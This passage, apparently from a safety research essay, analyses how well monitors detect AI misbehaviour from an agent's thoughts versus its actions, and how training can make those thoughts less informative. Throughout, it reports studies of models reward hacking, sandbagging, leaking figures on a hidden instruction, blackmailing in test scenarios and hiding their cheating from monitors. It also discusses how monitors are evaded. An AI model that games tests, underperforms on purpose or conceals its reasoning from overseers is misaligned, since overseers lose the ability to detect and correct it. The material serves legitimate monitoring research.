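Here α_CoT is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the thoughts, and α_Prompt is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads only the prompt. Suppose an agent cheats on 70% of its attempts at a certain task. A monitor that reads only the prompt can be right 70% of the time by always answering "cheating". If the best monitor that also reads the thoughts is right 95% of the time, then δ, the difference between the two accuracies, is 25 percentage points.

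Anwar and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)).

I(Y; Z | X) is the *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much the thoughts reduce uncertainty about Y for someone who has already read the prompt. If it is zero, the thoughts cannot help. When Y is a yes-or-no property that is equally likely to be true or false given the prompt, one bit is enough to determine it with certainty. The thoughts must supply at least 0.119 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.531 bits for 90% and 0.919 bits for 99%.

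This definition compares the thoughts with the prompt alone, not with the actions. A large δ therefore doesn't mean that an action-only monitor is missing much. For that comparison, Anwar and colleagues prove another result:

0 ≤ α_Action − α_CoT ≤ √(2 I(Y; O | X, Z)).

Assuming that the property being monitored depends only on the prompt and the output, an ideal monitor of actions is at least as accurate as an ideal monitor of thoughts, and seeing the thoughts as well would not improve it. For example, an agent may plan to cheat and then change its mind, but whether the finished code cheats depends on the code, not on the earlier plan.

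Real monitors are far from ideal, as GPT-4o's results show. Anwar and colleagues explain that an agent's thoughts can contain, in plain language, something that a limited monitor would struggle to extract from the output. A monitor that reads only the thoughts can therefore beat one that reads only the actions. It can also do worse, because the thoughts may contain misleading justifications that distract it.

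The assumption is also less suitable when the monitor is looking for a motive. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their analysis applies to a property of the model or its computation rather than its output. Even an ideal monitor might need to see more than the actions to detect such a property.

### When the action is enough

The two invented examples below each compare a pair of agents that do exactly the same thing for different reasons.

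| Task | Agent A's thoughts | Agent B's thoughts | What both agents do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free some disk space | This database is an old copy that nobody needs | Deleting this database will hide my earlier mistake | Try to delete the live customer database |
| Make a program run faster | I have tried everything I can think of | I know a faster method, but I want to seem less capable | Make three small changes, then report that they found no further improvement |

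A reviewer can tell from the command alone that both agents should be blocked from deleting the database. Reading their thoughts would not change that decision, but it would help the developer decide what to do next, since Agent A needs better information and Agent B needs investigating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, finds that an action-only monitor can flag many types of severe misbehaviour because highly destructive actions are incriminating on their own.

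In the other example, the actions contain no evidence about which agent is holding back, so any monitor that sees only the actions must give both agents the same score. If it flags 5% of honest failures like this one, it will also flag 5% of the deliberate ones, and a more capable monitor would do no better. OpenAI gives an example of the same kind, *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms. To tell deliberate failures from honest ones, the developer would need evidence from outside the trajectory, such as whether the agent usually solves similar problems.

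This is also a problem during training. A grader gives both agents the same score for the same three changes and the same report, so training reinforces deliberate underperformance as much as an honest attempt.

The test-cheating that Baker and colleagues studied is easier to address because the evidence was in the agent's actions, although GPT-4o often missed it. A stronger monitor, or one with more time to read the code, could catch much of what GPT-4o missed without seeing the agent's reasoning.

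### A wider set of tests

In December 2025, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability*, a much broader study with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each evaluation, an agent does a task and a monitor then answers a question about what it did. The evaluations fall into three groups.

| Type of test | What the monitor has to work out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a change to the task influenced the agent | The researchers add a hint to a question and ask whether it affected the answer |
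| Process | Which steps the agent took | A mathematics problem can be solved only with certain theorems, and the monitor has to tell which the agent used |
| Outcome-property | Whether the result has a certain property | A coding task has tests that an agent can cheat, and the monitor looks for cheating |

The main score, g-mean², multiplies recall by the share of negative cases that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. The three invented monitors in the table at the start of this section would score 0.40, 0.68 and 0.69. The last two scores are almost equal, although one monitor raises ten times as many false alarms as the other. Honest trajectories usually far outnumber bad ones in real use, so the extra false alarms could leave nobody with time to read the alerts. A g-mean² score is therefore no substitute for recall at a fixed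 false-positive rate.

Guan and colleagues found that monitors did substantially better with access to an agent's thoughts than with its actions alone. Most of the models they tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and longer thoughts were generally easier to monitor. Letting a weak monitor use more computation on each judgement of a stronger agent improved the monitor's results, and improved them more when it could read the agent's thoughts.

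The average gap across these tests depends heavily on which tests are included. If a hint leads an agent to choose option B in a multiple-choice question and the agent answers only "B", an action-only monitor has almost no evidence of the hint's influence, since many agents would choose B without it. Only the outcome-property tests check directly for features such as cheating. The average therefore measures how much the thoughts explain about an agent's behaviour in general, and can't be used to estimate how many harmful actions a reviewer would miss.

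### A newer model with less informative thoughts

OpenAI used this set of tests, with some additions, to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol was the monitor for both models. The monitor still did substantially better when it could read the reasoning than when it could see only the actions, but the difference was generally smaller for Astra.

| What the monitor reads | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
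|---|---|
| Thoughts only | Lower at most lengths of thought |
| Actions only | Higher |
| Thoughts and actions | Lower at most lengths of output |

The thoughts-only score fell mostly because Astra wrote shorter thoughts, some of them empty or nearly empty. On several tasks, the two models scored about the same when OpenAI compared longer thoughts of equal length. But in the tests on destructive actions and health questions, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote more. In these two tests, the researchers' change to the task affected Astra's answers, but the reason Astra gave in its thoughts seemed unrelated to the change.

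On coding tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating, Astra's reasoning often described its workaround as an ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol's more openly described the same kind of step as bypassing a restriction. Astra's wording could make the workaround easier for a monitor to overlook, though OpenAI doesn't regard it as proof that Astra was hiding anything on purpose.

The higher action-only score sounds reassuring, but OpenAI examined the five tests with the largest improvements and found very different causes.

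| Test | Why Astra scored higher than Sol |
|---|---|
| Health questions that include a patient's opinion | Astra's answers more often acknowledged the opinion's influence |
| Science questions with added information | Astra's answers more often acknowledged using the information |
| A work task with a hidden instruction to leak confidential figures | Both models leaked the figures, but Astra hid them less skilfully |
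| Tasks that require the user's confirmation | The monitor missed two cases involving Sol |
| Coding tasks that require cheating to pass | The monitor wrongly flagged some of Sol's honest attempts |

Only the results on health and science questions show that Astra's answers had become more transparent. The leak was easier to catch because Astra was worse at concealing it, and that advantage could disappear if a later model were more skilled. The other two differences came mainly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. Some results also rest on very few cases, since OpenAI required only three examples of the property in question to report a result on an outcome test.

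Access to a model's reasoning will help a monitor less if models need to write less of it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how well models solve competition mathematics without any written reasoning. OpenAI reports the institute's estimate that Astra can solve about half of the problems that take people 30.9 minutes, and Sol about half of those that take people 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. If an agent can do a harmful task without writing any reasoning, even a monitor allowed to read its reasoning can check only its actions.

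### Models that reason in loops

A *looped* architecture is one way to let a model do more reasoning internally. An ordinary language model passes its calculations through a stack of layers once for each token it writes. A looped model passes them through the same layers several times, so it can do more work before writing anything. Some observers have speculated that Astra has this design and that this is why its thoughts are less informative.

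*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested the idea in October on Ouro, a family of small open models from ByteDance. The larger Ouro model has 48 layers and normally runs through them four times, for an effective depth of 192. The researchers could raise the number of loops to six or eight without changing anything else.

They used eight sets of questions and added a cue to each question, such as a user's guess at the answer. They then checked whether a monitor could tell from the model's thoughts that it had relied on the cue. A correct answer doesn't prove that it had, because the model might have found the answer anyway. Suppose the model succeeds 20% of the time without the cue and 80% with it. At least

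(0.80 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 75%

of its successes with the cue must then be due to the cue. A monitor that flags 75% or more of those successes gets full marks. One that flags 45% scores 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%.

In some runs, Wang and colleagues told the model not to reveal the cue's influence. Under that instruction, the smaller Ouro model became harder to monitor on three of the eight sets when it used more loops.

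| Questions | Score with 4 loops | Score with 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The other five sets showed no consistent decline. Neither shorter thoughts nor changes in accuracy explained the drop. In one logic puzzle, the model with four loops openly worked toward the user's guess. With six loops, it treated the guess as a check on its own work, and with eight, it gave the same answer without mentioning the guess.

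This is good evidence that extra loops can make some reasoning less visible, but it comes from one family of small models, run with more loops than their default. Wang and colleagues also compared another looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Under the same instruction, it averaged 78.8%, and the ordinary models averaged from 66.2% to 79.3%. The models differed in training as well as design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of looping. Still, it gives no reason to assume that every looped model is harder to monitor.

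Action-only monitors scored much lower than monitors that read the thoughts. On three of the question sets, where the cue was an extra condition for the model to consider, more loops significantly reduced the action-only score but barely changed the score of monitors that read the thoughts. Looping seems to have made the thoughts more useful on these questions, because monitors could learn less from the answers alone. The action-only results deserve some caution because one passage describes the action-only monitor as reading the thoughts too. This is probably a mistake, since the paper has a separate condition in which the monitor reads everything.

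### Why one figure does not carry over

How much an action-only grader misses depends on the kind of misbehavior, so the 35-point difference that Baker and colleagues found doesn't apply to every case. For the database deletion, the gap should be close to zero, because the command is plainly dangerous. For the agent that pretends it can't speed up a program, an action-only grader can do no better than chance, so the gap depends entirely on how honest the agent is in its reasoning.

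A written plan greatly helps a monitor that can barely follow the agent's code, but it adds less for one that reads the code well. Extra text can also do harm by persuading the monitor to excuse a dangerous action, which is why Anthropic's auto mode doesn't show its monitor the agent's words. Actions can even be more useful to a monitor than thoughts. When OpenAI instructed models to carry out hidden sabotage, monitors that could see the actions caught significantly more of it than a monitor that read only the thoughts.

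To find out what its grader misses, a developer therefore has to test that grader on its own agent's trajectories, separately for each kind of harm. The result may also change with the next model, as it did between Sol and Astra.

### The case for publishing the gap

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, argue that leading AI developers should each regularly publish how well a monitor does with actions only, thoughts only and both. The results should include an overall figure and separate figures for each type of threat. They also want one of the scenarios to involve biased reasoning in the thoughts, to test whether it misleads the monitor.

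Keeping an agent's reasoning readable may require a developer to give up a more efficient design. Davies and Bearman think this is justified only if reading it improves monitoring. If the gap shrinks between monitoring with the reasoning and monitoring actions alone, either the reasoning has become less informative or action-only monitoring has improved. Developers should then reconsider how much effort to put into keeping the reasoning readable.

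Those two causes call for very different responses, but you can't tell them apart by the size of the gap. The recall figures in this example are invented, and all use the same false-positive rate.

| Model | Recall from actions | Recall from actions and thoughts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Newer model with clearer actions | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| Newer model with less informative thoughts | 60% | 70% | 10 points |

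Supervisors lose nothing when an agent's actions become clearer, and they depend less on its thoughts. But if the thoughts become less informative, supervisors miss three times as many bad trajectories as before, even when they read everything. Publishing the results for each monitor, as Davies and Bearman propose, would show which change had happened. Astra's results reflected both changes, and the improvement in its action-only results was partly an artefact of the tests.

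Davies and Bearman also expect publishing the figures to affect developers' behaviour. Without publication, models' thoughts could become less informative over several generations, and outsiders might notice only after monitoring had failed. Each company may also hesitate to make sacrifices to keep thoughts readable if its competitors don't, and shared figures would help companies check on one another. Publishing them should take little extra work, because developers already release safety reports with their models.

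All three developers in the audit already publish some form of comparison between monitoring with and without access to the reasoning. OpenAI was the first to include it in a standard model release, with GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026. Anthropic reports results for both conditions, and Google DeepMind reports them for actions alone, reasoning alone and both together. But the companies use different tasks, conditions and measures, so nobody can use these figures to rank the companies by how much worse monitoring gets without the reasoning.

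Davies and Bearman leave the choice of tests to the developers, both to let methods improve and because a fixed test is easier to game. This makes companies harder to compare, which weakens the argument that publication would let competitors check on one another. Davies and Bearman suggest using a shared set of threat scenarios and letting qualified outsiders see the raw thoughts, so that they can repeat the developer's measurements.

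Publishing the results also doesn't force a developer to act on them. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI released Astra while acknowledging the decline in its monitorability, which suggests to them that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. OpenAI defended the release by saying that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. It also said it would not accept further decline beyond a limit without new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it did not specify the limit.

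## What happens to reasoning that is left ungraded

The main argument for grading only actions is that penalising a model's thoughts can teach it to stop writing down its plans while still carrying them out. In an invented example, a coding agent makes three attempts at a bug it cannot fix honestly. One grader gives a reward of 1 if the tests pass, and a second reads the thoughts and deducts 0.5 if they mention cheating. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the three attempts.

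| Attempt | Reward without the penalty | Advantage | Reward with the penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly and fails | 0 | −0.67 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | +0.33 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 | +0.33 | 1 | +0.50 |

If the tests reward cheating, training reinforces it equally whether or not the model mentions it in its reasoning. Adding a penalty for reasoning that mentions cheating means that training reinforces only silent cheating. Training still favors cheating over an honest attempt, because the penalty doesn't change what the tests reward.

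### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google accidentally also applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google did not use the run for any released model.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

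If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46. A developer who tracked only the wording would have thought hacking had more than halved.

In a comparable run without access to the thoughts, the model's use of hacking-related words stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although it comes from a single comparison. After the penalised run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks.

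Baker and colleagues had found the same pattern in March 2025 when they deliberately penalised their agents' thoughts. A small amount of this training did make the agents more capable and better behaved, which is partly why developers might be tempted to try it.

Grading a model's thoughts doesn't always make them noticeably less useful to monitors. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, Carroll, Korbak and colleagues (2026) examined several incidents of accidental grading at OpenAI and found no clear sign of this harm. They could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and OpenAI still aims not to grade thoughts.

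In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the safety research group Redwood Research accepts that the evidence rules out a huge effect. But it points out that the thoughts could have influenced the graders too weakly for OpenAI's methods to detect, yet strongly enough to do serious damage over a whole training run.

### How pressure on actions reaches the thoughts

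Leaving an agent's thoughts ungraded does not fully protect them from training pressure. The same network usually writes both the thoughts and the actions, so a habit it learns in one can carry over to the other. For this reason, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that training final outputs to look good could also put pressure on the thoughts. For example, if a grader marks down messages in which an agent admits to skipping a test, the agent may also stop admitting this in its thoughts.

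Thoughts can also change because they affect which action comes next. Let z be a thought, a the action that follows, and r(a) the grader's score for the action. The average score after thought z is

Q(z) = E[r(a) | z].

If the training update covers the thought as well as the action, as in He, Ding and colleagues' DeepTool, a thought z becomes more likely when Q(z) is above the average for all the agent's thoughts in that situation. This happens even if the grader doesn't read z.

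Suppose an agent is about to loosen a test. When it writes "I'll get round this check", it tends to make an obvious change that the grader often catches, so its average reward is 0.3. When it writes "I'll tidy up this check", it tends to make a subtler change, and its average reward is 0.8. If it writes each thought half the time, the overall average is 0.55, so the frank thought has an advantage of −0.25 and the euphemism has an advantage of +0.25.

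Agents also learn useful reasoning this way, since thoughts that lead to better work earn higher scores. Farquhar expects slanted reasoning to appear wherever early reasoning leads to a decision that is rewarded for being correct. His team's loan agent concealed its use of nationality even in the run that accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality.

A developer could limit these effects by using separate models for thinking and acting, or by applying the reward only to the action tokens. The two changes address different problems.

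| Arrangement | Can habits carry over through shared weights? | Does the action's score reinforce the thought? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, with the reward applied to everything | Yes | Yes | No extra cost |
| One model, with the reward applied only to actions | Yes | No | The reward does not directly teach better reasoning |
| Two models, with the reward applied to both | No | Yes | The developer has to train and run a second model |
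| Two models, with the reward applied only to the acting model | No | No | A second model, and no reward for better reasoning |

Even the last arrangement does not guarantee useful thoughts, because the acting model could learn to ignore what the thinking model writes. The plan would then be readable but of little use for predicting what the agent will do.

### Thoughts that describe the wrong task

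Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found a similar disconnect in ordinary models. They trained three open models on tasks where the reward depended only on the output and favoured something other than what the prompt asked for. For comparison, they trained the same models with a correct reward.

| Task | What the flawed reward favoured | Hack rate with the correct reward | Hack rate with the flawed reward |
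|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 0% | 100% |
| Score two answers that people liked equally | Preferring Gemini's answer to Claude's | 0% | 93–100% |
| Write a correct program | Passing some tests but failing others | 11–15% | 59–67% |

A monitor then read the prompt and the thoughts, but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task. It flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. In the first task, a model could write three times the word limit after thoughts that were mostly about staying within it. In some coding runs, the thoughts shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

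Training can therefore make thoughts misleading by changing the behaviour while leaving the thoughts much as they were. This happened even without an explicit conflict between the prompt and the reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the monitor still did poorly on average. It did better with one model whose thoughts listed the many topics it planned to cover, which suggested a long answer.

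A stronger monitor helped only when the thoughts contained relevant evidence. In the coding task, it could spot a faulty program if the model had drafted the program in its thoughts. In the judging task, it caught no more hacks than a weaker monitor, because the judge rarely mentioned in its thoughts which company's model had written an answer.

These hacks may be unusually easy to do without planning. A model can exceed a word limit just by continuing to write, so the results may not apply to long tasks in which an agent has to work out a hack in its thoughts. Some of the hacks are also easy to detect from the output. Counting the words would catch every hack in the first task, and running all the tests would catch those in the third. Biased scores are harder to detect, because a strong preference for one answer could be an honest opinion. A developer could test for bias by swapping the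 labels that show who wrote each answer.

### Making the thoughts informative again

Yan and Hewitt reduced the problem by telling the model what its reward favoured. They saved the model's outputs and rewards throughout an initial training run, then had another language model compare them and write several descriptions of the reward. They kept the description that most increased an untrained model's reward when they added it to the prompt. According to one description for the judging task, the reward favoured Gemini's answer regardless of quality.

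They then started training again. Half of the attempts at each problem included the description in the prompt, but the model learned to produce all of them from the original prompt alone. This taught it to write about the reward in its thoughts even without the description. The monitor caught 85% of hacks, up from 18%.

The models still hacked in 79% of cases, down from 87%, so the method mostly made bad behaviour easier to see. It also caused more false alarms about correctly trained models, especially in the judging task. The description may be more useful than the retrained model, because a developer who learns that the reward favours Gemini can correct the reward.

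Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, instead reward thoughts for helping to predict the output. For each prompt x, the model writes n thoughts and an output after each. The reward for thought z and its output o is

r = (1 / |o|) × [log p(o | x, z) − log((1/n) Σ p(o | x, zₖ))],

where |o| is the output's length and the sum covers all n thoughts. Suppose there are four thoughts. The one that came before the output gives it a probability of 0.8, and each of the others gives it 0.1. The average is 0.275, so the part in brackets is log(0.8 / 0.275), or about 1.07. If all four thoughts give the output the same probability, the reward is zero, because reading the thought doesn't help anyone predict the output.

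This method grades the thoughts, but it doesn't reward them for looking acceptable. The thought "I'll delete the test" can earn a high reward if the model then deletes the test. The method also uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to evade a particular one.

A model could still raise the reward for informativeness by inventing a private code that links its thoughts to its outputs. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given thought. They apply the reward only to the thought's tokens and the penalty only to the output's tokens. They also concentrate training on the least informative thoughts, so that the model cannot raise its average by improving thoughts that are already clear.

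They tested the method on a small coding model that had learned to cheat while hiding this from a monitor of its thoughts.

| Training | Hacks caught | Honest attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for informative thoughts, without the penalty | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for informative thoughts, with the penalty | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Rewarding the model just for writing more raised the share of hacks caught to only 3.9%, although the thoughts were about as long, so length doesn't explain most of the improvement. Even after the improvement, the monitor missed more than 60% of the hacks, so it is better to avoid teaching a model to hide its reasoning than to rely on repairing it later. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't manipulate its thoughts.

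### Good behaviour with and without reasons

Leaving reasons out of training may also make good behaviour carry over less well to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic using fictional scenarios that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They trained the model to imitate different sets of examples, then measured how often it did any of these things.

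| Training examples | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| The assistant behaves well in similar scenarios | 15% |
| The assistant also discusses its ethics and values | About 3% |
| The assistant gives users thoughtful advice about their own dilemmas | About 1% |

The roughly 10,000 examples in the second row all showed the right action but helped only a little. The advice examples worked best, although the dataset was much smaller and the examples were much less like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the assistant took no action.

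The explanations may not account for the whole difference. The better examples came from prompts that encouraged ethical behaviour, and the advice examples went through several rounds of editing. The final rewrite brought each answer closer to Anthropic's written principles for Claude, and without it the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%. The quality of the explanation therefore seems to matter a great deal.

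Training on scenarios close to the test can also make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in very different situations, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. The two models differed in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

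A simpler experiment by Anthropic shows why training on actions alone can leave it unclear what a model has learned. Anthropic first trained two models on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, affordability for one model and pro-American values for the other. It then trained both on identical examples of those preferences, but they generalised differently, in line with the reasons in their documents. An agent that learns only from approved actions might likewise leave a database alone because the data belongs to someone else, or because deleting databases tends to get a low score. In the second case, it might still delete valuable data stored in another form.

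A developer can do all of this without grading private thoughts. In Kutasov and colleagues' main comparisons, the model's extended thinking was off, and the reasons appeared in its replies to users. An action-level grader can judge those replies because each message is one of the agent's steps. A model trained to give principled explanations might still write principled-sounding thoughts regardless of what it does, and these experiments did not test for this. Kutasov and colleagues also do not claim that teaching a model reasons would stop it from learning to hack when its training rewards hacking.

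### Choices for a developer

The safest way to keep an agent's thoughts out of the reward is to remove them before the grader receives the trajectory. Telling the grader to ignore them is less reliable, because they may still affect its judgement. Developers also need to check that the removal works. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that mistakes can carry over to later models if a company uses an affected model's thoughts to start training the next one.

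Scoring messages needs similar care. An agent that deletes a failing test and admits it should score at least as high as one that deletes the test and says nothing. Otherwise training discourages the admission, and the habit of leaving such things out may spread to the agent's reasoning. The grader can find the deletion in the log of tool calls and penalise both agents for it.

Using separate models for thinking and acting makes most sense when the thoughts are an important safeguard and the developer can accept some loss of performance. A developer who keeps a single model can still reduce the pressure toward misleading thoughts by fixing rewards that favour hacks, since fewer such thoughts will then lead to high scores.

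To check whether thoughts remain informative, a developer can include tasks in which a program reliably detects cheating from the actions, then measure how often the thoughts reveal it. The developer should repeat this measurement during training, because Google's model became less open within a single run. The results should stay out of the reward, or the model may learn to write informative thoughts only on tasks that resemble the tests. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets from OpenAI's wider set of tests and code for scoring them.

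## Deciding whether short-horizon training is worth its cost

A developer who trains an agent one step at a time gives up every strategy whose value the overseer cannot recognise in advance, including both reward hacks and very good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that human experts understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Ordinary reinforcement learning lets an agent move outside that area, better oversight enlarges it, and MONA gives the agent no reason to leave it.

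With short-horizon training, the developer loses strong moves like AlphaGo's Move 37. An expert who had to score that move in advance would probably have called it a blunder, so training on expert approval would have made such moves rarer. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could ever produce one. AlphaGo could learn the move because its training credited every move that led to a win. In Go, the reward has no flaw to exploit, so the developer would get nothing in return for losing these moves.

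In other tasks, according to Farquhar and colleagues, the choice depends on how much good or harm an unfamiliar strategy could do, and on how likely training is to find each kind. One can write this as a rough inequality. Let p be the chance that long-horizon training finds a good strategy the overseer would not have recognised, and G the gain from it. Let q be the chance that it finds a harmful one, and H the harm. If a short horizon prevents a share s of the expected harm, and judging the steps costs an extra C, the short horizon is worthwhile when

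s × q × H > p × G + C.

With invented values of p = 20%, G = 10 and C = 1, the short horizon loses 3 units of value. If H = 1,000, q = 1% and s = 0.5, it prevents 5 units of harm, so the developer should use it. If q is 0.1%, it prevents 0.5 units, so the developer should not use it. The answer depends heavily on q, which is hard to measure because it concerns strategies that overseers may fail to notice.

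### How an agent can outperform its overseer

An agent trained with MONA can outperform its overseer, because judging a step is usually easier than finding it. Suppose a programmer would think of the best database design on only one project in ten, but recognises it whenever somebody proposes it. An agent that tries many designs could learn from the programmer's approval to propose the best one every time. It could also work faster than any person, or explain a new idea well enough for the programmer to see its merits.

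Farquhar and colleagues expect that MONA could produce superhuman agents that are better than agents trained to imitate people. AlphaGo's Move 37 is a different case, because experts could neither find the move nor recognise its value when they saw it.

### When MONA's developers would use it

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, which they considered too weak and too limited in their uses to justify its drawbacks. They recommended better monitoring first.

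Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money using a computer and discovers that it can do this by sending people ransomware. An overseer who never thought of this would probably still scan outgoing code, and the scan would catch it. But if the developer also penalizes the agent for the scanner's alarms during ordinary training, a capable agent might learn to disguise the code instead of abandoning the attack. Farquhar and colleagues argue that MONA would not teach the agent to do this, because disguised code looks no more useful to the overseer than plain code. This protection would fail if the agent disguised and sent the code in a single step and the scanner's penalty counted towards that step's reward.

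Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. A developer may therefore need MONA early if it can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and the monitor might miss some of them. They also think MONA may become necessary, though not sufficient, once agents can copy themselves or stop people from correcting them.

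### Whether serious reward hacking is still rare

This advice assumed that developers could notice and fix reward hacks before they did great harm. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and the MONA paper's senior author, also said at the time that little serious reward hacking was happening.

By 2026, it was no longer safe to assume that leading models wouldn't cheat. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) gave leading models from 2025 opportunities to cheat in eight settings. In one, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, a customer service agent could improve its ratings by sending the rating link less often to angry customers. Every one of these models cheated at least some of the time in most of the settings. Allowing a model to give up, or telling it not to exploit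 a particular flaw, reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it.

They also compared four pairs of open models, before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model cheated more in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 43% in the settings without coding and 301% in those with it. The researchers suggest that the increase may have been larger with coding because much of the training used coding tasks.

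This is good evidence that reasoning training encourages cheating, but it doesn't show how often training teaches the multi-step hacks that MONA addresses. The researchers built the settings to make cheating possible, and many of the cheats needed only one step. For example, one model had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. It read the program that would check its work, saw that the program checked only the format, and invented a summary. The summary would have passed even if the model had never read the program.

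Xiaomi's coding agents are better evidence of multi-step hacking in a working system. They found published fixes and used them to write their own. Xiaomi noticed the problem and took steps against it, as Farquhar and colleagues expected developers to do at this stage. But public reports can only describe hacks that somebody noticed, so they can't show that developers are catching most hacks.

### Ngo's objection that approval rewards the same plans

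Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that rewarding an agent's steps by approval would bring back the dangers of rewarding results. To guide a capable agent, an overseer has to predict what each step will lead to. If the predictions are good enough, the overseer will reward much the same plans as someone who waits for the results, including plans that manipulate the overseer. Ngo doubted that predictions could be detailed enough to guide useful work but too vague to make the overseer reward manipulation, because he thought engineering generally needed more precision than persuasion. To approve making a particular bolt for a rocket, for example, an overseer has to foresee a design the agent will finish months later.

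He supported this with some mathematics. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in situation s, and s′ the next situation. Every approval function has a matching reward function for ordinary training:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max over a′ of M(s′, a′).

Suppose an overseer gives a file search an approval of 0.6. The best next action ends the task and has an approval of 0.9. With γ = 1, the search gets a reward of 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 and the last action gets 0.9. The total is 0.6, the same as the search's approval. An agent that maximises the total of these rewards therefore chooses the same actions as an agent that maximises approval one step at a time.

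Shah accepted the mathematics but thought that people's mistakes in giving approval would be less dangerous, because a small error in a reward for results can make a disastrous strategy the best one, while a small error in approval probably won't. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles because this earned more reward than racing properly, but a person watching would not have approved of the circling.

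Ngo replied with the example of an agent that collects berries. He argued that if the overseer approves whatever leads to more berries, the agent will learn to seize power and resources, just as it would if it were rewarded for each berry. Shah answered that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world would disapprove.

They agreed that their main disagreement was whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought people often do. For instance, most people don't work out the consequences before they reject killing one person for organs that would save five. He also expected the overseer, with help from AI systems, to be more capable than the agent.

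The test-writing experiment gives Shah some support, because grading only whether each test was correct was enough to produce better programs. But correct tests are easy to recognise, and Ngo was concerned with agents that find new approaches to hard problems. He pointed out that scoring every move would have required AlphaGo's developers to understand each move's advantages, which he thought would have delayed the system by years or decades.

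Ngo also pointed out that an overseer can judge an email much better after seeing the reply. Shah suggested that the overseer could watch the whole attempt and then go back to approve each step. Ngo answered that this would again reward manipulation spread over several steps, and Shah agreed that approving steps in hindsight would be a mistake where manipulation was the concern. MONA, which came later, rules out this kind of hindsight, so developers who use MONA have to accept less accurate judgements.

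### Short-sighted training and far-sighted agents

Ngo also objected that short-sighted training does not necessarily produce a short-sighted agent. Shah agreed and said he had never considered a short-sighted agent to be a major benefit of the method.

Steven Byrnes has described how an agent could develop far-sighted goals even if training rewards only the present step. Supervisors approve steps that they expect to turn out well, so an agent that cares about how things turn out will often score well, and training then strengthens its long-term goals. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent might sacrifice approval for something it wanted more. If the first such act were irreversible, a low score afterwards would come too late.

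Farquhar and colleagues don't fully answer this, because MONA removes only the training incentive. In the inequality, s is therefore less than 1 by an unknown amount.

### How selection can bring back long-term incentives

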